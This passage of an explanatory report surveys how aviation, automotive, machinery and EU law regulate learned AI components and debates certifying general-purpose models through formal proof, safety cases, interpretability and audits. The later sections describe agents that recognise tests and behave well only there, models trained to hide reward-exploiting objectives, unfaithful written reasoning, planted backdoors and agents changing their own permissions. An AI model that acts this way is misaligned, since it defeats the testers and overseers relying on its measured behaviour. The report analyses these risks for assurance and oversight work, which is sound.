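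EASA said in the concept paper that it would draw partly on this committee's work to complete its suggested means of compliance. A manufacturer that applies before the standard is published therefore has to agree more of the details directly with EASA, and risks designing its evidence around objectives that later change.

### Daedalean's traffic detector

Such an approval can take years. Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on learning assurance, developed a system that uses cameras and a neural network to find nearby aircraft and show them to the pilot. The application for certification dates from December 2021, and the expected approval date has slipped repeatedly. In 2025 the defence company Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean.

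CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said EASA might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026. It doesn't name the system, but the description fits Daedalean's. AVweb's report on EASA's AI conference in September 2026 described several cockpit and certification tools but mentioned no such approval. EASA may well not have certified the system yet, but an omission from one news report is weak evidence.

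EASA gives an improved visual traffic display as an example of a Level 1A system, so the manufacturer would not have to show the pilot why the network had reported an aircraft. The pilot could often check the report by looking out of the window. Engineers and the authority would still need explanations of the model, because development explainability applies at every level.

Most of the evidence would concern performance. The manufacturer would define the distances, backgrounds and weather in which the detector works, and show that its images represent them. It would then measure missed aircraft and false alarms, test the finished code on the aircraft's processor, and provide monitors and data recording. According to CAPA's summary, EASA also expects to keep assessing the system's safety once it is in service.

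EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* uses visual traffic detection as its detailed example. It has a chapter on explainability, but its chapter on safety assessment deals with unusual inputs, uncertainty, the network's assurance level and the conventional software that tracks aircraft from one image to the next. If the network misses an aircraft in one image but finds it in those before and after, the tracking software can fill the gap. Tracking helps much less when the same cause spoils every image, as with Pai's "no entry" sign.

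### The American approach

Unlike EASA, which has published objectives, the FAA has published a strategy, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The FAA proposes to work within existing aviation rules where it can, begin with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards. It distinguishes learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. Developers can assure each version of a learned system before release, but a learning system needs assurance throughout its operation. The FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility remains with the people who design and use it.

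An American applicant may therefore have to settle more of its evidence case by case, which gives manufacturers more freedom to propose an argument based on measurement, as Durand and colleagues did. EASA's applicants have a more predictable list, but some entries have no established means of compliance. The joint standard could reduce this difference if both authorities accept it.

### Cars and machines

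In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A camera network can fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting its use, and verify the result by testing. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving on public roads or running simulations, and have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, they watch for scenarios they missed.

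This suits a neural network well because it doesn't assume that anyone can write a complete specification. It also doesn't require anyone to explain the network, though an explanation could help with the search, as the heatmaps did for the warehouse truck's engineer.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, management of its data, and an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Explanations can be part of that evidence. Priyadershi and colleagues' results suggest that how much an explanation contributes would depend on its type and the claim it has to support.

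For machinery and other industries, the nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It covers how a system uses AI and sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to Class I technology. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that establish the necessary properties. For Class III, they can't identify sufficient methods.

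A short rule list in a machine guard might belong in Class I, because an inspector can read it like other software. The warehouse truck's network would be in Class II at best, and its manufacturer would have to show that testing and other measures were adequate. The report treats transparency and explainability as factors that affect risk. It also discusses using a conventional component to supervise a learned one, as the truck's laser scanner supervises its network.

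A technical report gives guidance but contains no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with one as it can with IEC 61508. ISO and IEC have begun work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, as well as any features that help explain its output.

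Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The Act doesn't set a number, and a single figure would make little sense for products as different as lifts and recruitment software. Providers have to state their system's accuracy and how they measured it. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider chose beforehand. Other articles require automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after the product goes on sale.

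For the warehouse truck, a statement that the network misses fewer than 1% of people under described conditions would be directly relevant to Article 15. A heatmap might help an operator interpret an output, but it wouldn't measure accuracy. For some high-risk systems, Article 86 also gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. That right helps someone challenge a refused loan, but it doesn't require the provider to establish how the network computed the score.

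The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Prompt Media's *UE vrea să simplifice normele privind IA* (2026) reported the political agreement in May. Systems used in fields such as employment, education and critical infrastructure must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028. The agreement also clarified how the Act relates to the rules for machinery, so that manufacturers don't face duplicate requirements. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

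Late standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards to turn the Act's general duties into requirements an assessor can check. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and their first public enquiry, on a draft quality management standard, began only that October. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Without such a standard, a provider has to justify its own reading of words such as "appropriate".

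Most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to aviation. Article 108 instead requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements. A manufacturer of a cockpit system will therefore deal with transparency and accuracy through EASA's specifications, once they are final. The Act treats cars similarly, through the type-approval rules that govern whether a vehicle model can go on sale.

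### The requirements compared

None of these regimes makes formal proof of a network's behaviour a general condition of approval or allows an explanation to replace tests. They differ more in how specific their requirements are and whether those requirements are binding.

| Regime | Explanation | Proof | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (guidance) | For developers and authorities at every level; for users from Level 1B | Promising for robustness; expected to be needed when checking the conversion to aircraft code | Independent test data, coverage of the ODD, repeated tests on the final code | Inputs, outputs and confidence, with data recording; extra safeguards if the model stays opaque |
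| FAA roadmap (strategy) | No specific objective | No specific objective | Existing methods where they fit, with new industry standards | Throughout operation for systems that keep learning |
| ISO 21448 (standard for cars) | Not required, but can help find hazardous scenarios | Not required | Known hazardous scenarios, plus a search for unknown ones | Watching for new hazards after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (specification for AI in cars) | Possible evidence in the safety argument | Possible evidence in the safety argument | Tests against the AI system's safety requirements | Safety measures during operation |
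| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (guidance across industries) | A factor in assessing risk | One possible method | Depends on the use and class of the technology | Supervision by conventional components as one option |
| EU AI Act (law, with aviation and cars treated separately) | Enough transparency to interpret and use the output | Not required | Metrics and thresholds chosen in advance; accuracy stated in the instructions | Logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale |

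## Whether large general-purpose models change the question

An operational design domain is harder to define for a large language model than for a runway detector, which has one task and whose manufacturer can list most of the conditions it will meet. People use the same language model to draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and they find new applications after release. Because the model has no fixed task, its developer would have to set limits on everything people might type. If the model can also browse the web or run programs, the developer would have to limit what it might do with those tools too.

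Nobody can write a complete specification for a large general-purpose model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases.

The models are also too large for current verifiers. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what these tools can usefully handle. The image classifier in the 2026 verification competition had only 138 million parameters.

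Testing also has a new weakness, because a language model, unlike a runway detector, may pick up on signs that it is in a test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could behave well only when it detects such signs. Suppose a coding agent takes a dangerous shortcut in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never takes the shortcut in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.2%. It has a 55% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, compared with 0.24% if it treated tests like real tasks.

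### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the verification researcher Sanjit Seshia, make the most ambitious case for proof. They argue that developers of the most capable systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing alone isn't enough to meet them. Testers spent months examining ChatGPT, for instance, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and engineers with better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

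Dalrymple and colleagues define a "guaranteed safe" system as one with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide.

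| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited, or that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of a panel of human judges | A formal statement of a comprehensive safety property |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

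The proposal doesn't require anyone to verify the language model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust. The specification says that the new program must do the same as the old one and not contain certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier accepts it only with a proof that it meets the specification. If the language model is wrong nine times out of ten, the developers lose time, but the verifier accepts no faulty translation. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even if finding it took an enormous search.

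Something similar is possible for physical systems. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the proposal, describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler backup. The verifier only has to check, over the next few steps, that the backup could still return the system to safety, not prove that the advanced controller will always act safely. In the warehouse truck, an opaque model could propose each manoeuvre, and the verifier would reject any that left too little room to brake.

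### Objections to the proposal

Hatfield-Dodds, speaking for himself and not his employer, objects that the three components only shift the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson develops this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). One of his examples is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80%.

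The co-author replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct, and it may be enough for a safety proof. Engineers can treat human behaviour the same way, by proving that the system is safe for every behaviour in a broad set. Verifiers take the same conservative approach with ReLUs, and it has the same drawback here. A set broad enough to be realistic may include behaviour that no useful system could withstand.

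Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the risk of a wrong world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that someone has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a system makes one decision a minute and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, and the defenders answer that short guarantees are still useful because operators can verify the system again before each new period. But 365 daily guarantees of 99.86% multiply to the same 59%. Renewal helps only if someone finds and corrects the errors in the world model between periods, which depends heavily on the runtime monitor.

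The dispute over DNA shows how much the choice of specification matters. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the proposal also includes a narrower goal, a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers could plausibly build that machine, because it compares sequences with a list. But it wouldn't stop a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, which is the case that makes people worry about very capable models.

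The proposal is therefore strongest when the output is a formal object, such as a program, and people can state what it should do. It is much less useful for conversation. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace learned models at the tasks those models do best. He also points out that a tool becomes an agent as soon as someone asks it for the best action and runs the answer in a loop.

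### What the Safeguarded AI programme has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested whether the idea is practical through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. It hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

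The programme has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been successful. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its demonstrations in physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, those demonstrations were based on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which events had disproved.

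Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce verified software and models, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and one idea is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An American military research programme, HACMS, provides a precedent. Its verified software withstood testers' sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter.

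Most of this work is still in progress, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. A team working on medicine supply chains produced one of the few concrete results ARIA describes. It interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The models may be useful, but they don't provide a guarantee about an AI system.

ARIA attributes the change of plan to the speed of AI progress and the politics, so the change doesn't show that the original idea was mathematically unsound. Under the new plan, the programme mainly uses general-purpose models to verify other things. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI agents can help researchers depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are. A proof checker catches a false proof, but people still have to notice when an agent has written a specification that omits something important.

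### Building a safety case for a general-purpose model

Developers who can't prove that a model is safe can still make a safety case for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about such cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as at an early stage. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which, judging by its title, extends the idea from deployment to training.

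Joshua Clymer and co-authors, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sort the possible arguments into four types:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the model might be able to, but safeguards would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model would not cause one, even if it could.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe.

The inability argument is the simplest, because developers can support it by showing that the model fails at dangerous tasks. Once the model succeeds at them, the argument no longer holds and developers need one of the other three.

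Suppose a bank wants to use a coding agent and has to show that the agent is very unlikely to expose customer records in the next year. Engineers would first list the ways this claim could be false. The agent might copy the records out of the bank, write code with a security hole, or change its own permissions. They would then divide the claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. Conventional access controls might stop the agent from copying records out, and engineers might be able to prove that they do. Reviewers and automated checks would look for security holes, and engineers would plant some holes to measure how many are missed. Engineers would also run tests to estimate how often the agent tries to change its permissions.

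The last piece of evidence depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in real use. A reviewer should ask for support for this assumption, because if the agent can recognise a test, the measured rate may be far too low. Interpretability may help here, whereas more tests of the same kind won't.

### What interpretability contributes

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Researchers found patterns in its internal activity related to recognising artificial situations, then repeated some of the safety tests with those patterns suppressed. The model misbehaved more often in some of the repeated tests, so its original results had partly depended on recognising that it was being tested. Behavioural tests alone could hardly have shown this.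 But the researchers could suppress only the patterns they had found, and suppressing a pattern may also change other behaviour.

In another experiment, reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train such models, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

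This is good evidence that auditors should have more than chat access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, since the successful teams could also search the training data. The sample is also small, and even if the three teams counted as independent trials, three successes out of three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that misses up to 63% of such objectives. The teams also knew there was something to look for.

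Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is unlikely to produce highly reliable evidence that a model isn't deceptive. Researchers' tools leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and it is very hard to show that deception is absent. He still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate formal proof, similarly consider interpretability useful but do not think it gives the strong assurance that formal verification can.

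There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how someone who trains a model could hide a trigger that changes its output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find the trigger efficiently only by running the model. For certain simple types of network, even someone who can read every weight and all the training data can't find it efficiently. These networks are far simpler than language models. The theorem also concerns deliberate sabotage, so it doesn't show that accidental faults are equally well hidden. But it does rule out an efficient general method for establishing from a network's weights that it has no hidden faults.

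Interpretability is therefore more convincing in a safety case when it reveals a problem than when it finds none, as with the truck's heatmaps. The bank's engineers could reasonably reject an agent because an internal pattern showed that it recognised their tests. If they found no such pattern, they would have to try their method on models trained to recognise tests before treating the result as evidence of safety, much as the truck's manufacturer could test its heatmaps by planting shortcuts.

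Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more ambitious use, in which automated tools would extract a readable procedure from a trained model and engineers would prove the procedure safe. They suspect that a world model will often be easier to produce than such a procedure, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing it well. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs also start from an explanation, but they covered only very small models.

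### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anyone can read these steps, so they look like the explanation that heatmaps fail to provide. A monitor can also search them for signs of trouble, such as a plan to delete a failing test instead of fixing the code.

The reasoning steps a model writes out aren't necessarily a true account of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The driving model that Priyadershi and colleagues studied had a similar weakness in its silent failures.

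A model can easily use a hint on a multiple-choice question without mentioning it in its written reasoning. It may be less able to omit the steps of a long and difficult plan, because it needs to write them down to carry the plan out. Written reasoning could therefore be quite good for detecting complicated misconduct but poor for explaining simple decisions. That makes it more useful for monitoring than for certification, though its usefulness for monitoring depends on how developers train their models. OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra. If a safety case relies on reading a model's reasoning, monitorability would have to be measured again for every new version.

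### Who could certify such a model

No authority certifies language models as EASA certifies aircraft. The closest American equivalent is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, it is the first American law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

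From 2028, such a company must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, and how it reviews these measures before deployment. An outside auditor then checks the company's compliance each year. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes these checks as audits against the safety framework. Companies publish redacted summaries, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the reports.

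A company can pass an audit of this kind even if its model is dangerous. Suppose its framework says that it will test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, and will add safeguards if the model succeeds in more than 20% of trials. The model succeeds in 18%, and the company releases it without safeguards. An auditor who checks only compliance would find that the company had run the test and followed its rule. A certifier would have to ask whether 20% was a reasonable limit and whether the trials resembled a real attack, and could refuse approval if either answer was no.

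Aviation certifiers examine the product, but they also spend much of their time on the manufacturer's process. They compare that process with objectives the manufacturer didn't write. The software has stated requirements, and the aircraft can't enter service without approval. In Illinois, by contrast, the company writes most of its own framework. Its duty before releasing a model is to publish a report, which it may do on the day of release.

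One provision comes closer to an assessment of the model by requiring the framework to describe how the company uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. These evaluators could test the model itself, but their findings would not amount to a certificate.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, who objected to the audits because auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. He is probably right about checking whether a company followed its own procedures, which resembles what accountants already do. TechNet's objection is stronger if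 people expect the auditors to judge whether the models are safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI released a framework designed to fit the laws of Illinois, California and New York on the day the House passed the Illinois bill. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. This category is separate from high-risk systems, for which the EU has postponed the obligations. The framework draws on risk management standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI but doesn't set a failure rate for any model.

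Federal arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements based on models' capabilities, but Congress has not passed any.

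If a legislature wanted certification, it would have to decide what the certificate should cover. A general-purpose model has no stated task, so its certificate would have no contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, to refer to. A certificate for the bank's coding agent could name the records to protect, the agent's permissions, the monitors and the period covered. An assessor could then test those safeguards and require proofs for the simplest of them. The bank would need a new assessment if it gave the agent access to another system. Another company that wanted to use the same model would need its own assessment.
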